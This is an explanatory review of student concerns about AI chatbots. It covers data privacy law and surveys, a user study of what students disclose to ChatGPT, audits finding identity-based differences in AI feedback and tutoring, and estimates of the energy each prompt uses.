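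OpenAI's published terms allow for outside reviewers, so anyone who read them had notice. Under contextual integrity, the test is instead whether the flow of information matches what people in that setting reasonably expect. Someone typing alone into a chat window may not expect anyone else to read the messages, even after clicking "agree". Consent is an even weaker justification in Tom's case, because he didn't agree to any terms.

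### What FERPA and the GDPR require

In the United States, the Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act (FERPA) of 1974 covers schools and universities that receive federal education funding. It generally forbids them to disclose identifiable information from a student's education records without consent. One exception lets a university give records to a contractor that does work its own staff would otherwise do, if the university controls how the contractor uses them. This exception can cover a campus chatbot. FERPA binds institutions, not students, so it does not apply when Ines pastes her own draft into a free account. It could apply if her lecturer pasted her marked essay into one.

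The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which the United Kingdom has kept in a similar form, covers personal data more broadly. An organisation needs a lawful basis to use personal data, must tell people what it does with the data, and may not collect more than it needs or keep it longer than necessary. People can ask for a copy of their data and, in many cases, for its deletion. Health information, such as Tom's depression, has stricter protection. When a student uses a personal account, OpenAI decides how to use the data and has these duties. Under a university contract, the university normally has the main responsibility and OpenAI acts on its instructions.

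Constantin points to a 2025 ruling by the EU's highest court that the company that collects the data is responsible for informing users. For Project Lily, that would be OpenAI, not the firms that employ the reviewers.

*PIPEDA Findings #2026-002* (Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada, 2026) reports a joint investigation into ChatGPT by the federal privacy commissioner and three provincial commissioners. They accepted that OpenAI's purposes in developing the product were appropriate, but also considered how it had collected personal information from each kind of source, since collection can be improper even when the purpose is legitimate.

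### Which recipients students would accept

Few surveys ask students who should see their data, which is the central question in contextual integrity. *Towards an AI Buddy for every University Student* (Martínez Moreno, Christen and Bernstein, 2026) is an exception. The survey, from April 2024, asked 926 students at the University of Zurich about a hypothetical "AI Buddy", a digital assistant that would accompany each student through the whole degree. Students could approve several recipients for the data the assistant would collect. Given the survey's date, the results are a baseline rather than a picture of current opinion.

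| Who should have access | Share of students |
|---|---|
| The student | 91.4% |
| The AI Buddy development team | 69.3% |
| Researchers, for academic purposes | 57.1% |
| Authorised university officials, for administration | 38.7% |
| Other students, for research | 31.0% |
| University officials, for assessment | 23.2% |
| Contracted outside companies, for research | 19.7% |
| External companies | 5.0% |

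The purpose of access mattered as well as the recipient. Support for access by university officials was 15.5 points lower when the purpose was assessment rather than administration. Retrieving chats to investigate suspected cheating would be closer to assessment.

The 69.3% approval for the development team is harder to apply to real products. Students may have pictured a team inside the university, but most campus chatbots run on a commercial company's model, and only one student in twenty would give external companies access. The percentages may also be a little low, because some students probably skipped boxes they would have ticked if asked directly. For example, 8.6% did not approve access for themselves, and it is unlikely that all of them wanted to be denied access to their own data.

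Students' willingness to share also depended on the kind of data. Four in five would share their academic schedule and 67.6% their study materials, but only 34.6% would share their personal schedule and 12.2% their browsing history. Ines's draft falls into two of these categories, since it is study material that contains something personal.

When the researchers asked students to describe their concerns in their own words, "data" appeared 508 times and "privacy" 124 times. The most frequent word among the benefits, "time", appeared 168 times. These counts exaggerate the difference, because a program counted words, not students, and anyone who wrote "data protection" was counted under both words. Even so, the students raised data privacy themselves, which the British students did not do when HEPI asked how AI had affected their university experience. The questions differed, though, because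 the Zurich students were considering a system that would follow them for years, and the British students were looking back on tools they already used.

Only 6% of the 915 students surveyed in January 2025 for *The impact of generative artificial intelligence on academic development of Chinese students* were dissatisfied with existing tools' privacy protection, but 41.20% named ethical and privacy concerns as a major challenge. The larger figure includes worries about authorship and cheating, so it is best read as an upper limit on the share who had privacy in mind. Many more students named inaccurate answers (81.42%) and over-reliance (65.36%).

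School pupils seem to raise privacy less often still. For *ChatGPT-5 in Secondary Education*, Sivenas (2025) taught 109 Greek pupils aged 16 to use ChatGPT over three days in autumn 2025, then interviewed 36 of them. Asked about the chatbot's limitations, 21 mentioned inaccurate answers, 11 anxiety about its feedback and four (11%) privacy. Those four did not know where the chatbot stored what they typed or who could see it. *Artificial Intelligence in Secondary Education* (Sivenas and Maragkaki, 2026) reports an earlier study, from May 2024, in which five of 45 pupils (also 11%) raised privacy in answer to an open question.

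The pupils had a reason to think about privacy, because one exercise in each study was to create a CV for a summer job. The teacher asked them to give the chatbot personal details for it, and some were reluctant. Only one pupil in nine mentioned privacy shortly afterwards, so the share who think about it while asking for help with algebra is probably lower. However, the interviews lasted no more than ten minutes, and pupils who talked about wrong answers may have run out of time before raising a second worry.

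### What ten students did with sensitive details

Surveys and interviews depend on what students choose to report. Nezhad and colleagues, from the University of Massachusetts Amherst and New York University, instead watched students use a chatbot. Between March and June 2025, they put up a poster at a large public university in the north-eastern United States and recruited ten undergraduate and master's students of computer science. All ten already used ChatGPT, most of them daily. Each received a $70 gift card and learned only afterwards that the study was about privacy.

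The researchers built a copy of ChatGPT's interface and connected it to GPT-4o, the OpenAI model behind ChatGPT at the time. Each student completed two sessions over Zoom, one to four days apart, while sharing their screen and thinking aloud. The tasks were ordinary, such as summarising emails, finding a rule in a long housing contract and drafting a message. The researchers had placed names, addresses, dates of birth and social security numbers in the documents.

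The first session used the plain interface. In the second, a panel opened beside the chat whenever a student tried to send a message containing any of six kinds of detail: names, email addresses, phone numbers, physical addresses, Social Security numbers and dates of birth. The student could replace the detail with a label such as "[SSN]", swap it for a fake one, make it more general (for example, by giving only a year of birth), or send the message unchanged. The panel also had shortcuts to ChatGPT's settings for opting out of training and switching off memory. The researchers left some sensitive details, such as bank account numbers, out of the panel to see whether students would look for them.

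Without the panel, eight of the ten showed no sign of thinking about privacy and sent most of the sensitive details in their documents. A ninth removed the sender and recipient from some emails but stopped in later tasks. The tenth barely used the chatbot. Nobody opened the privacy settings, although they were in the same place as in the real product.

With the panel, eight students disguised at least some of the flagged details, and three of the eight disguised all of them. Four began cutting sensitive passages by hand before sending, but only after the panel had appeared at least once. Five used at least one of the two settings. The panel had much less effect on how students handled details it did not flag. One student searched for them, and four others noticed or suspected such details but did nothing about them.

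### Why they disclosed

Eight of the ten decided what to share based partly on what the chatbot needed for the task. One kept the names in a set of emails because the summary would make no sense without them. Another removed every flagged item from a housing contract because none of them affected the rules on maintenance. This is close to the weighing of benefit against risk that researchers call the privacy calculus.

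Effort also affected whether students anonymised their prompts. One student who would not normally bother did so because the panel let them do it with one click. Another refused to use fake names because that would have meant changing them all back in the chatbot's reply.

Two students thought it was safe to share only part of a person's details, and one of them copied an insurance document starting just below the name. Nezhad and colleagues point out that AI systems can now link scattered details across sources, so leaving out the name protects a person less than it seems to. Students also differed over whose information needed care. One was warier about typing their own contact details than someone else's, and admitted that this was "not good". Another did not mind sharing details because the details were their own.

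Four students opted out of sharing data for training and five left sharing on. One of the five had said they would opt out but changed their mind after reading the description in the settings window. The researchers had copied that description from ChatGPT, and they note that it presents the benefits of sharing without mentioning the risks. Of the four who opted out, one trusted the company to keep its promise and so stopped using the panel. Another doubted that opting out would guarantee anything.

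### Ten students and a fixed order

Ten people are enough to show a range of reasons but not to estimate how common each one is. The ten were volunteers who answered a poster, and even in a random sample of that size, eight out of ten would be compatible with anything from 44% to 97% of all such students. Computer science students probably know more than most about how companies store data, so students in other subjects might disclose even more, and might also be more easily alarmed by a warning.

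Another difficulty is that the panel always came in the second session. The researchers prepared two versions of the tasks and gave each version first to half of the students, so a difference in the documents cannot explain the change. But by the second session the students had practised the tasks, and some may have thought about what they had pasted the first time. Practice alone seems an unlikely explanation, because the one student who was careful in the first session became less careful as it went on, and the four who started cutting passages by hand did so only after seeing the panel. Reversing the order for half of the students would have caused a different problem, since anyone who saw the panel first would have remembered it in the session without one. Giving the panel to one randomly chosen group and the plain interface to another would avoid both problems.

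The panel may also have revealed the purpose of the study. Students who see a warning about sensitive information while sharing their screen with a researcher can guess what the researcher hopes they will do.

There is also a bias in the other direction. The social security numbers were part of the exercise, so nobody risked anything by sending them, although the instructions encouraged students to treat the documents as real. People may guard their own records more closely in their own accounts, but one participant wrote in the survey afterwards that they normally just paste information into chatbots and do not use the privacy features.

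## Bias in chatbot answers: what students notice and what audits find

A name or first language in a prompt can affect a student's privacy and also change the chatbot's answer. In the latest HEPI survey, 32% of British undergraduates ticked "biased results" as something that put them off using AI. They might have had this kind of unequal treatment in mind, among other things.

### What students may mean by "biased"

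Researchers define algorithmic bias as a systematic difference in a system's output that disadvantages or misrepresents a group. An image generator that draws almost every manager as a man misrepresents women, and anyone who asks for a few pictures can see it. It is much harder to notice that a chatbot disadvantages a group by giving its members less useful comments on their essays.

Students also use the word "bias" more loosely. Some mean that a chatbot works better in English than in their own language, or takes most of its examples from the United States. Others mean a political slant, though two students with opposite politics could both call the same debate summary biased. A student may also just mean that the answer was wrong. An invented reference is an error, and it is a bias only if such errors affect some groups or subjects more than others.

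Survey questions sometimes combine bias with factual error. *Generative AI Practices, Literacy, and Divides* (Savoldi, Attanasio and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 1,906 Italian-speaking adults, conducted between May and August 2025. The 1,533 who had used a chatbot in the past year were asked whether they had ever come across errors or biased examples in a chatbot's answers. About 40% had, and another 24% were unsure. The figures don't distinguish people who had seen a stereotype from people who had seen a wrong date.

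Of the 334 people who described what they had seen in written comments, 100 described made-up facts, such as references to laws that do not exist. Gender or racial bias came up in 55 comments, including pictures that showed managers as handsome middle-aged men and poor people as people of colour. Another 24 people had noticed that the chatbot defaulted to masculine forms in Italian, and 11 found the answers too uniform or too centred on the English-speaking world. The people who described gender or racial bias were about one in six of those who commented and fewer than 4% of all users, but commenting was optional, so more users may have noticed it. The respondents were volunteers of all ages, and only 28% were under 35, so students may have noticed different things.

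Invented facts came up nearly twice as often in the comments as gender or racial bias. HEPI listed false results as a separate option, so error probably accounts for little of its 32%.

### Why one student rarely sees unequal treatment

Suppose Ines, the history student, pastes the same essay about compulsory volunteering into two new chatbot conversations. She mentions that English is her second language in the first and says nothing about herself in the second. The essay has a lower-case "i" in one sentence and an unsupported claim in the next. In the first conversation, the chatbot tells her to capitalise the "I" and corrects two spellings. In the second, it asks for evidence for the claim and suggests answering a counterargument.

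Every comment in both replies is accurate. If Ines had seen only the first reply, she would have fixed her spelling and had no reason to suspect that the chatbot could have commented on her argument. She can see the difference only by comparing the two replies, and students rarely have a reply written for somebody else.

Two replies would not be enough to show bias either, because a chatbot picks its words partly at random. If Ines submitted the essay a third time, again without describing herself, she would get a third set of comments. She would need to know whether describing herself changed the comments more than resubmitting the same prompt would.

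Tan, Phalen and Demszky (2026), in *Marked Pedagogies*, identified the 20 words that most clearly set apart the feedback models gave on essays by English language learners, such as "spelling", "vocabulary" and "verb". Not counting very common words and words about the essay topic, these words made up 4.9% of the feedback when the prompt did not describe the student, and about 8.7% when it described the student as an English learner. In a reply with 100 counted words, that is about five words against nine, which is hard to judge by eye.

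If each word were an independent random draw, then in about one pair of replies in six, the reply to the English learner would contain no more of these words than the other. Averaged over 600 essays, the chance variation in the difference would be only about 0.15 of a word, compared with a real difference of 3.8. The true variation is larger because words in real replies depend on each other. This variation is why researchers need hundreds of essays and why a student with two replies cannot be sure.

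In a paired-prompt audit, researchers make this comparison on a large scale by sending a model requests that are identical except for the student's stated identity. *From Superficial Outputs to Superficial Learning* (2025), a review, summarises an earlier study by Warr in which ChatGPT 3.5 scored identical school essays differently depending on the writer's stated race, income and school type. The scores also depended on the order of the prompts within a conversation, so each request needs its own conversation, and a student who asked both questions in one chat could get a misleading result.

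The same difficulty applies to stereotypes in stories. Talukdar and Salmani (2026), in *AI, Bias, and Inclusion*, had GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, write 360 stories about a day in the life of people in nine jobs, without mentioning gender in the prompts. The main character was a man in 38 of the 40 stories about construction workers and a woman in 36 of the 40 about nurses. Across all nine jobs, 188 main characters were men and 172 were women. A student who asked for one story about a nurse would probably get a woman and not notice a bias. Most nurses in many countries are women, so someone who thinks stories should match the workforce would object to the nurse result much less than someone who thinks they should ignore it.

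Parents and teachers also have trouble spotting bias in documents about individual pupils. *Autoscoring Anticlimax* (2026) compared AI-written special-education plans for pupils of three racial or ethnic groups. The plans recommended timers to keep the pupil on task in 48% of cases for one group, and in 4% and 10% for the other two. A timer is a sensible suggestion in any single plan, so the difference appears only when plans are compared.

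Small tests can also produce conflicting results. Common Sense Media, an American organisation that reviews technology for families, tested AI tools for teachers and found racial bias in the behaviour plans the tools generated. According to Route Fifty's *AI teacher tools display racial bias when generating student behavior plans* (2025), developers said they did not replicate the findings. If the output varies between attempts, a rerun with too few plans could miss a real difference, and a small original test could find one that is not there.

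### What students say they have noticed

Talukdar and Salmani also surveyed 100 students at Mount Royal University in Calgary, Canada, in early 2026. Of these, 89% agreed that AI algorithms can be biased, but only 41% said they had personally experienced bias from an AI system. Another 37% were unsure, 17% said they had not experienced it and 5% preferred not to answer. A single user can rarely detect unequal treatment, so "unsure" is a reasonable answer, and the 17% who said they had not experienced bias could not really know.

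In one clear case, a student asked ChatGPT about acne and the reply described them as a Black male. "I never told the AI my race," the student wrote. ChatGPT may have guessed, or used something saved from an earlier conversation. The student noticed because the reply stated the assumption, and would have had no sign of it if ChatGPT had only recommended different products.

The sample was small and 71% male, and 15 students failed an attention check. The researchers kept those students in the main results and also analysed the other 85 separately.

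Their main result is an "awareness-trust gap" of 57.2 percentage points, the difference between average agreement with three statements about bias (76.7%) and four about trust (19.5%). The bias statements were that algorithms can be biased (89%), that AI can learn unintentional bias from data (86%) and that minorities are under-represented in training data (55%). The trust statements covered trusting AI to make ethical decisions (19%), being comfortable with AI in hiring (16.3%), finding it acceptable for AI to grade video interviews (10.2%) and believing that the people behind AI will follow guidelines on equity, diversity and inclusion (32.3%).

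The size of this gap depends on which questions are compared. It is 22.7 points between the under-representation of minorities (55%) and the inclusion guidelines (32.3%), and 78.8 points between the first statement (89%) and the video interviews (10.2%). Neither figure is more correct than 57.2, because agreement with a fact about algorithms and comfort with a hiring practice are different measures.

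A student who believes that AI can be biased, and therefore doesn't want it to judge job interviews, is being consistent, so the gap is not evidence of a contradiction either. The gap would be 100 points if every student reasoned this way on every question, and zero if every student knew about bias but trusted AI anyway. Talukdar and Salmani note that the result seems to reflect critical thinking, but they also call it a paradox. None of the four trust questions was about using a chatbot for coursework, so the gap does not show whether these students would trust its comments on an essay.

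The difference between 89% and 41% is more useful because both answers are about bias. It suggests that most students learn about the problem outside their own chats.

People notice bias when they have something to compare. For *Bias, Accuracy, and Trust*, Gaba, Wall and colleagues (2025) interviewed 25 ChatGPT users between February and September 2024, recruited mainly through universities and social media. Nine were non-binary or transgender, eight were women and eight were men. Twenty-three had encountered bias. That share can't be generalized to all users, because the researchers selected people partly for their differing knowledge of bias in AI.

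Several of the participants' examples of bias involved two contrasting answers. When one participant asked about chief executives, the chatbot mentioned a woman's "beautiful dress" and "grace" but a man's leadership. When another asked about leaders, it used "Mr. President" for men but "Miss" for the participant's mother, who was also a president. Others said ChatGPT corrected their slang without being asked or favored widely accepted and historical information.

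The researchers then showed every participant stories that ChatGPT 3.5 had written about a man, a woman, a non-binary person or simply "a person". For the last topic, applying for a job, participants saw all four versions together. Non-binary and transgender participants objected that the stories about non-binary characters reduced them to a struggle with gender. Women criticised stories in which women were emotional or hesitant and men were confident. Some men noticed stereotypes too, but none found the stories about men or women offensive. One participant from an oppressed group said lived experience made sexism and racism easier to spot. A survey in which most respondents are men may therefore undercount the bias that other students notice.

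Students who ask a chatbot the same question in two languages can notice when it answers better in one. Some of the 14 Mongolian undergraduates interviewed in August 2024 for *From Access to Realized Affordances* reported that chatbots gave weaker answers in Mongolian than in English or Korean, and some had switched to English as a result. One found the answers incomplete because foreign platforms had integrated little about Mongolia. A Chinese student worried that AI interpretations could distort a culture's original meaning and then spread the distortion.

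An independent evaluation cited in the same paper supports the Mongolian students' complaint. It tested major models on educational tasks in nine languages, and the models tended to do worse on some tasks in languages with less training text. Switching to English avoids the problem only for students who write English well enough. It may also hide the problem from anyone who measures use, because students who switch continue to use chatbots as often as before.

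### Audits of writing feedback

For their audit, Tan and colleagues took 600 persuasive essays by American pupils aged about 13 or 14. Half argued about compulsory community service and half about whether aliens had made a hill on Mars that looks like a face. The researchers asked GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 Turbo and two versions of Meta's Llama to act as an English teacher and comment on each essay. Each model did this once without a description of the student and 12 more times with one added sentence, such as "The student is Hispanic / Latino," which produced 31,200 sets of comments.

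The comments changed with the description of the pupil. Comments for English learners focused on spelling and grammar, and those for pupils with a learning disability focused on shorter, simpler sentences. Pupils described as Black got more praise and more encouragement to write about personal experience, and one comment addressed the writer and peers as "young Black leaders". A pupil described as Asian was told to capitalise "I" to show "self-respect and attention to detail". Pupils described as White got more comments about evidence and argument.

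The researchers measured the change by finding the 20 words most typical of the feedback for each description and calculating what share of the feedback those words made up. The table gives the approximate shares, adjusted for the quality of the essay and the real characteristics of its writer.

| Description of the pupil | Share with no description | Share with this description | Share with the contrasting description |
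|---|---|---|---|
| English language learner | 4.9% | 8.7% | none tested |
| Learning disability | 3.3% | 6.6% | none tested |
| Low achievement | 10.6% | 13.0% | 6.4% (high achievement) |
| Unmotivated | 5.8% | 10.1% | 6.8% (motivated) |
| Black | 1.0% | 2.9% | 1.4% (White) |
| Hispanic | 1.7% | 3.7% | 2.0% (White) |
| Asian | 2.4% | 3.9% | 2.8% (White) |
| Female | 6.1% | 6.7% | 5.7% (male) |

The share for Black pupils nearly tripled, but the increase was only about two words in every hundred. The effect of gender was small by any measure. The figures also somewhat exaggerate the effects, because the researchers chose each set of words from the same feedback in which they then counted them. A word got onto the list by being more common with that description, so some increase was guaranteed. The lists still reflect more than noise, since the researchers kept only words that stood out in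 more than one model.

The race and gender results also depended on the essay topic. When the researchers analysed the two assignments separately, the two sets of lists shared 63–72% of their top words for learning needs and motivation, but only 24–38% for race and gender. Comments about leadership and social change suit an essay on community service much better than one about a hill on Mars. The researchers note that many of the words that differed were near-synonyms.

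Students seldom begin a prompt by stating their race, so the effects of weaker cues matter too. When Tan and colleagues gave the models only a name, such as Lakisha, Juan or Emily, the shifts were smaller and less consistent. The pupils' real characteristics, which a model could have inferred only from the writing, also had small effects, often about a tenth as large as the effects of an explicit description.

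All four of those models predate GPT-5. Du, Borchers and Cukurova (2025) included some newer models in *Benchmarking Educational LLMs with Analytics*, which audited only gender bias. They tested six models, including GPT-5 mini and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, on 600 argumentative school essays. In the first experiment, they changed male words to female ones (such as "he" to "she") in 300 essays and female words to male ones in the other 300.

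A program then converted each set of comments into a list of 3,072 numbers, with similar numbers for texts with similar meanings, and the researchers measured the distance between the two lists. They reported it as Cohen's *d*, which divides a difference by the typical spread of the data. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. Changing male words to female ones shifted the feedback in all six models, by 0.26 to 0.35 depending on the model and the measure of distance. Changing female words to male ones had almost no effect. As a check, the researchers resubmitted 300 essays unchanged, and the feedback barely changed.

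The one-way effect is hard to interpret because the two directions used different essays, so the asymmetry could come from the topics or from how many words changed. Some swaps also changed more than gender. In one of the paper's examples, "Seagoing Cowboys" became "Seagoing Cowgirls". The Seagoing Cowboys were a real group who took livestock to Europe after the Second World War, so the edited essay contained a factual mistake that a good tutor might correct.

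In the second experiment, the essays stayed the same and the prompt described the writer. Stated gender made no difference to the comments from Gemini 2.5 Pro or two DeepSeek models. It had a small effect on GPT-5 mini (about 0.2), a medium one on GPT-4o mini (about 0.6) and a large one on Llama 3 8B (over 1.1). The descriptions combined a name and pronouns with a single-sex school, so the models may have responded partly to the type of school.

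Du and colleagues also read a sample of the feedback and counted certain phrases, because distances between texts do not show which student got the better comments. Feedback for male writers more often supported their independence, with phrases such as "you could explore", while feedback for female writers was more controlling, with phrases such as "you must". Few students would notice this difference in tone in their own feedback, let alone attribute it to gender.

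### Audits of tutoring and explanations

Students also use chatbots to work through problems, where whether a tutor gives away the answer, breaks the problem into steps or misses a mistake matters more than its vocabulary. *EduFair-Bench* (Zhao, Radmehr and colleagues, 2026) tested whether five AI tutors responded differently to different students, using about 1,900 school questions in mathematics, physics and chemistry. The tutor's prompt described the student's gender, immigration background, first language or family income. To keep everything else constant, another model played the student with the same instructions each time.

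A separate model scored each of the tutor's turns, for example on whether it had identified the student's mistake. The researchers checked this scoring against three human judges on 180 turns and found high agreement. They then compared the two conversations for each question and calculated a number between −1 and 1. Zero means the differences in favour of each group balance out, and 1 or −1 means every difference favours the same group. They treated anything beyond 0.10 in either direction as meaningful.

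The largest gaps were in physics, where the gap by first language reached 0.28 for a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek model and 0.21 for GPT-5 mini, and the gap by immigration background reached 0.22 for the DeepSeek model. Gaps by gender and income were smaller and less regular. Llama 3.1 8B, the weakest tutor, had the smallest gaps with explicit descriptions, crossing the 0.10 threshold in only one of 12 combinations of subject and characteristic. But when the prompt contained only a name that suggested gender and ethnicity, its gap reached 0.205, so a tutor can look fair in one kind of test and not in another.

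One of the five was a general model given extra training to teach well. The training nearly halved the gap in the tone of its corrections in physics, but it widened the first-language gap in all three subjects, from 0.07 to 0.14 in mathematics.

These figures have two weaknesses. First, the researchers averaged the size of each gap and ignored its sign, so the averages show how differently a tutor treated two groups but not which group it helped more. This also means that chance alone produces an average above zero. With the 150 physics questions that GPT-5 mini answered, an even-handed tutor would still score roughly 0.08, and more if many pairs tied. A result just over 0.10 for that model is therefore weak evidence, but 0.21 is not. Second, as Zhao and colleagues acknowledge, simulated students may make different mistakes from real ones and ask for help at different times. They recommend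 studies with real students before anyone draws strong conclusions about classrooms.

In *Compounding Disadvantage*, Gupta, Patil and colleagues (2026) looked instead at how difficult the models' explanations were to read. They invented 100 Indian and 100 American student profiles, each combining characteristics such as income, disability, college and gender, and asked four models to explain mathematics and science problems to each student. They then used standard readability formulas, which rely mostly on word and sentence length, to assign each explanation a school grade level.

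Income significantly affected the grade level of explanations in all four models and both countries. For example, on Indian engineering entrance problems, GPT-4o mini wrote at grade 11.1 for high-income Indian students and 10.7 for low-income ones, a gap of less than half a school year. Disability usually led to simpler explanations, although GPT-OSS 20B did the opposite on the Indian profiles. Students who had attended Hindi or regional-language schools got simpler English than those from English-medium schools. Race, caste and gender mostly made no significant difference on their own. However, the effects of the different characteristics added up, and explanations for the most and least privileged profiles were up to 2.55 grade levels apart.

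*LLMs are Biased Teachers* (Weissburg, Anand and colleagues, 2025), an earlier audit of more than 17,000 explanations, found a similar pattern, with the most bias for income and disability and the least for gender and race. The tutoring audit found only small gaps for income, but it scored teaching moves rather than reading level, so it could miss a tutor that used simpler words for poorer students while asking them equally good questions.

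A lower grade level does not necessarily mean a worse explanation. Gupta and colleagues print two answers to a problem about a lamp and a capacitor connected in series to a mains supply. The answer for a wealthy student at an elite college scored grade 18.7, and the one for a poor, disabled student from a rural area scored 8.4. The first answer wrongly subtracts the lamp's 100 volts from the supply's 200 to get 100 volts across the capacitor. The two voltages do not peak at the same moment, so the correct figure is √(200² − 100²), or about 173 volts. Its final answer, 60 degrees, is still right. The second answer explains what a capacitor does, which many students would find more useful, but the researchers' length limit cut it off before it reached the solution.

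### Which adaptations students might want

Good human tutors also treat students differently. Tan and colleagues accept that some personalisation may be desirable, and Gupta and colleagues accept that simpler English may help students who are still learning the language. An audit that counted every difference as unfair would penalise a chatbot even when it did what a student asked.

One way to separate the cases is by whether the description is evidence of what the student needs. Dyslexia is a reason to use shorter sentences. Race is no reason to write about leadership, and family income is no evidence of how much physics a student knows. First language falls in between. If Ines tells a chatbot that English is her second language, she may well want more help with grammar, but she doesn't necessarily want less help with her argument, and a tutor could comment on both.

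A useful adaptation can still go wrong if the student did not choose it. In the Calgary survey, only 10% of students wanted a chatbot to adapt its answers to their accent, 43% did not, and most of the rest were neutral. Accent is a much more sensitive cue than a stated learning need, so this result is weak evidence of whether the same students would welcome simpler explanations on request.

The audits do not measure whether anyone learned less. Comments about spelling may help one pupil more than comments about evidence, and excessive praise may discourage another. To find out, researchers would have to give real students different kinds of feedback and compare their later work. Zhao and colleagues argue that deliberately exposing students to biased teaching would be unethical, which is one reason they used a simulated student.

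### Where the worries and the audits meet

Students who think chatbots reproduce stereotypes are right, at least about the models researchers have tested. The Italian users and the interviewees gave examples that resemble what the audits found, such as women described in terms of feelings and men in terms of achievement. The Mongolian students' complaint about weaker answers in their own language also has support.

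Students' examples are mostly about gender and race, but the tutoring and explanation audits found the largest gaps by first language, immigration, income and disability. This is partly because students can see that a chatbot has pictured a manager as a man, but not that it has given them a slightly simpler explanation. In the Calgary survey, 3% of students reported that an AI system had treated them differently because of their accent, and 28% were unsure. A student who got weaker physics tutoring because of their first language would have no more reason to report it than Ines had after reading her first reply.

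Students who use a personal chatbot without describing themselves probably face a smaller risk of unequal feedback than the audits' main figures suggest, because those figures come from prompts that state an identity outright. Removing a name from an essay before pasting it in protects privacy and also removes one cue to the student's identity. Students have less control over tutoring software that a school or university connects to its records. Tan and colleagues note that the education industry already has databases that link test scores and attendance with race, gender and income. If software adds such a profile to every prompt, the student's situation is much closer to the one in the audits, and the student may never see that description.

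None of these audits varied the politics of a question, so they don't address the concern of a student who ticked "biased results" because of a political slant. They also didn't compare the same essay in two dialects. Tan and colleagues cite earlier research that found language models favour standard academic English, which fits the interviewee's complaint about corrected slang, but their own audit changed only how the prompt described the writer.

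## The energy and water cost of a student's prompts

Environmental impact is the only one of the three worries that deterred more British undergraduates in HEPI's 2026 survey than in the previous one. It is also the easiest to express in numbers, but estimates vary widely. Bahi (2026), in *TokWatt*, compiled 134 published estimates of the energy AI systems use for particular tasks. Those for a short chatbot answer range from 0.03 to 3.3 watt-hours (Wh). A 10-watt bulb uses 1 Wh in six minutes.

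### Where the cost arises

When Ines asks ChatGPT to explain a treaty, specialised chips in a data centre compute the reply. These chips use most of the electricity, and ordinary processors and memory use some too. Nearly all of it turns into heat, which the data centre removes with fans or by evaporating water. The company also keeps spare machines running so that replies don't slow down when many people log on at once.

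Outside the data centre, power stations emit carbon dioxide and many evaporate water, while factories use energy and water to make the chips. In the United Nations University report *Environmental Cost of AI's Energy Use*, Aczel, Chamanara and colleagues (2026) point out that low-carbon electricity can still need a lot of water or land, so a prompt's environmental impact depends on where the data centre gets its power.

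The energy used to train a model is spread over all the prompts it later answers. *The SIMPLE Law for Energy Cost of LLM Inference* (2026) puts inference at up to 90% of the energy a model uses over its life. At 90%, training adds about a ninth to the energy of each prompt. It would add much more for a model that few people used.

### From 3 Wh to 0.3 Wh

In 2023 the researcher Alex de Vries calculated that a ChatGPT prompt used about 3 Wh, based on the specifications of Nvidia's A100 chip and an assumed size for GPT-3.5. GPTFootprint, a browser extension that Graves, Peng and colleagues (2025) tested on nine college students in *GPTFOOTPRINT*, still uses a similar figure of 2.9 Wh for every ChatGPT prompt.

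Josh You of the research group Epoch AI redid the calculation in February 2025 for a newer model, GPT-4o, on newer chips, and got about 0.3 Wh. In June 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that an average query uses 0.34 Wh, without explaining what the figure covered. *The environmental impact of ICT* (2026) gives 0.42 Wh for a reply of 500 tokens (words or pieces of words).

Google published the first measurement from a working product in August 2025. In *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale*, Elsworth, Huang and colleagues (2025) metered the machines behind the Gemini app and divided their energy use by the number of prompts. The median text prompt in May 2025 used 0.24 Wh. The AI chips accounted for 0.14 Wh, other processors and memory 0.06 Wh, idle machines 0.02 Wh, and cooling and power losses 0.02 Wh.

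| Estimate | Wh per prompt | Method | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| De Vries, 2023 | About 3 | Calculation | Servers, without cooling |
| Epoch AI, February 2025 | 0.3 | Calculation | Servers and cooling |
| Altman, June 2025 | 0.34 | Company statement | Not stated |
| Elsworth and colleagues, narrow version | 0.10 | Measurement | AI chips only, in the most efficient tenth of data centres |
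| Elsworth and colleagues, full version | 0.24 | Measurement | AI chips, other server parts, idle machines and cooling |

The recent figures are closer together than the hundredfold range suggests. Five estimates for standard ChatGPT, standard Gemini or a similar large service lie between 0.24 and 0.42 Wh after Bahi adjusts them to cover the same equipment. The lowest figure in the database is for a small open model, and the highest is de Vries's.

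De Vries's 2023 estimate may have been roughly right at the time, but it is a poor guide to a 2026 chatbot. Google's staff report that the energy used by the median Gemini prompt fell 33-fold in the year to May 2025, which implies about 8 Wh in May 2024.

The median is also a poor guide to a year's total. Elsworth and colleagues calculated the average energy per prompt for each model behind Gemini, ranked the models by that average, and reported the figure for the model that answered the middle prompt. Prompts that use a lot of energy barely affect that number. If nine prompts in ten used 0.24 Wh and the tenth used 4.7 Wh, the median would still be 0.24 Wh, but the average would be 0.69 Wh. Google also left out training, the internet connection and the user's own device. The company benefits from a low figure, and outsiders can't check the result without its internal data.

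### Long documents, reasoning, video and agents

Students do much more with chatbots than ask short questions, and the table gives the values Bahi derives for other tasks. In a reasoning answer, the model writes out hidden working before it replies. An agent calls the model repeatedly to carry out a job in many steps, often rereading everything it has done so far.

| Task | Central estimate (Wh) | Range (Wh) | Multiple of a short answer |
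|---|---|---|---|
| Short answer | 0.34 | 0.16–0.99 | 1 |
| One image | 1.2 | 0.63–13 | 3.6 |
| Longer answer, about 1,000 tokens | 2.3 | 0.97–3.2 | 7 |
| Question about a long document, about 10,000 tokens | 2.9 | 2.5–6.0 | 8.5 |
| Reasoning answer | 4.7 | 1.1–34 | 14 |
| One short video | 124 | 4.3–944 | 360 |
| One task given to a coding agent | 150 | 60–290 | 440 |

A student who uploads a long chapter and asks one question about it uses about as much energy as GPTFootprint assumes for every prompt.

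There is less evidence for the figures towards the bottom of the table. Nine of the ten estimates behind the reasoning figure come from one modelling study. *Where Does the Energy Go?* (2026) took measurements with extended thinking switched on and off, and found that it produced 21–75% more tokens per problem at almost the same energy per token. That is far less than a 14-fold increase, but the problems were hard enough to need long answers even without extended thinking. Extended thinking probably increases energy use by the largest proportion when the question would otherwise get a two-line reply.

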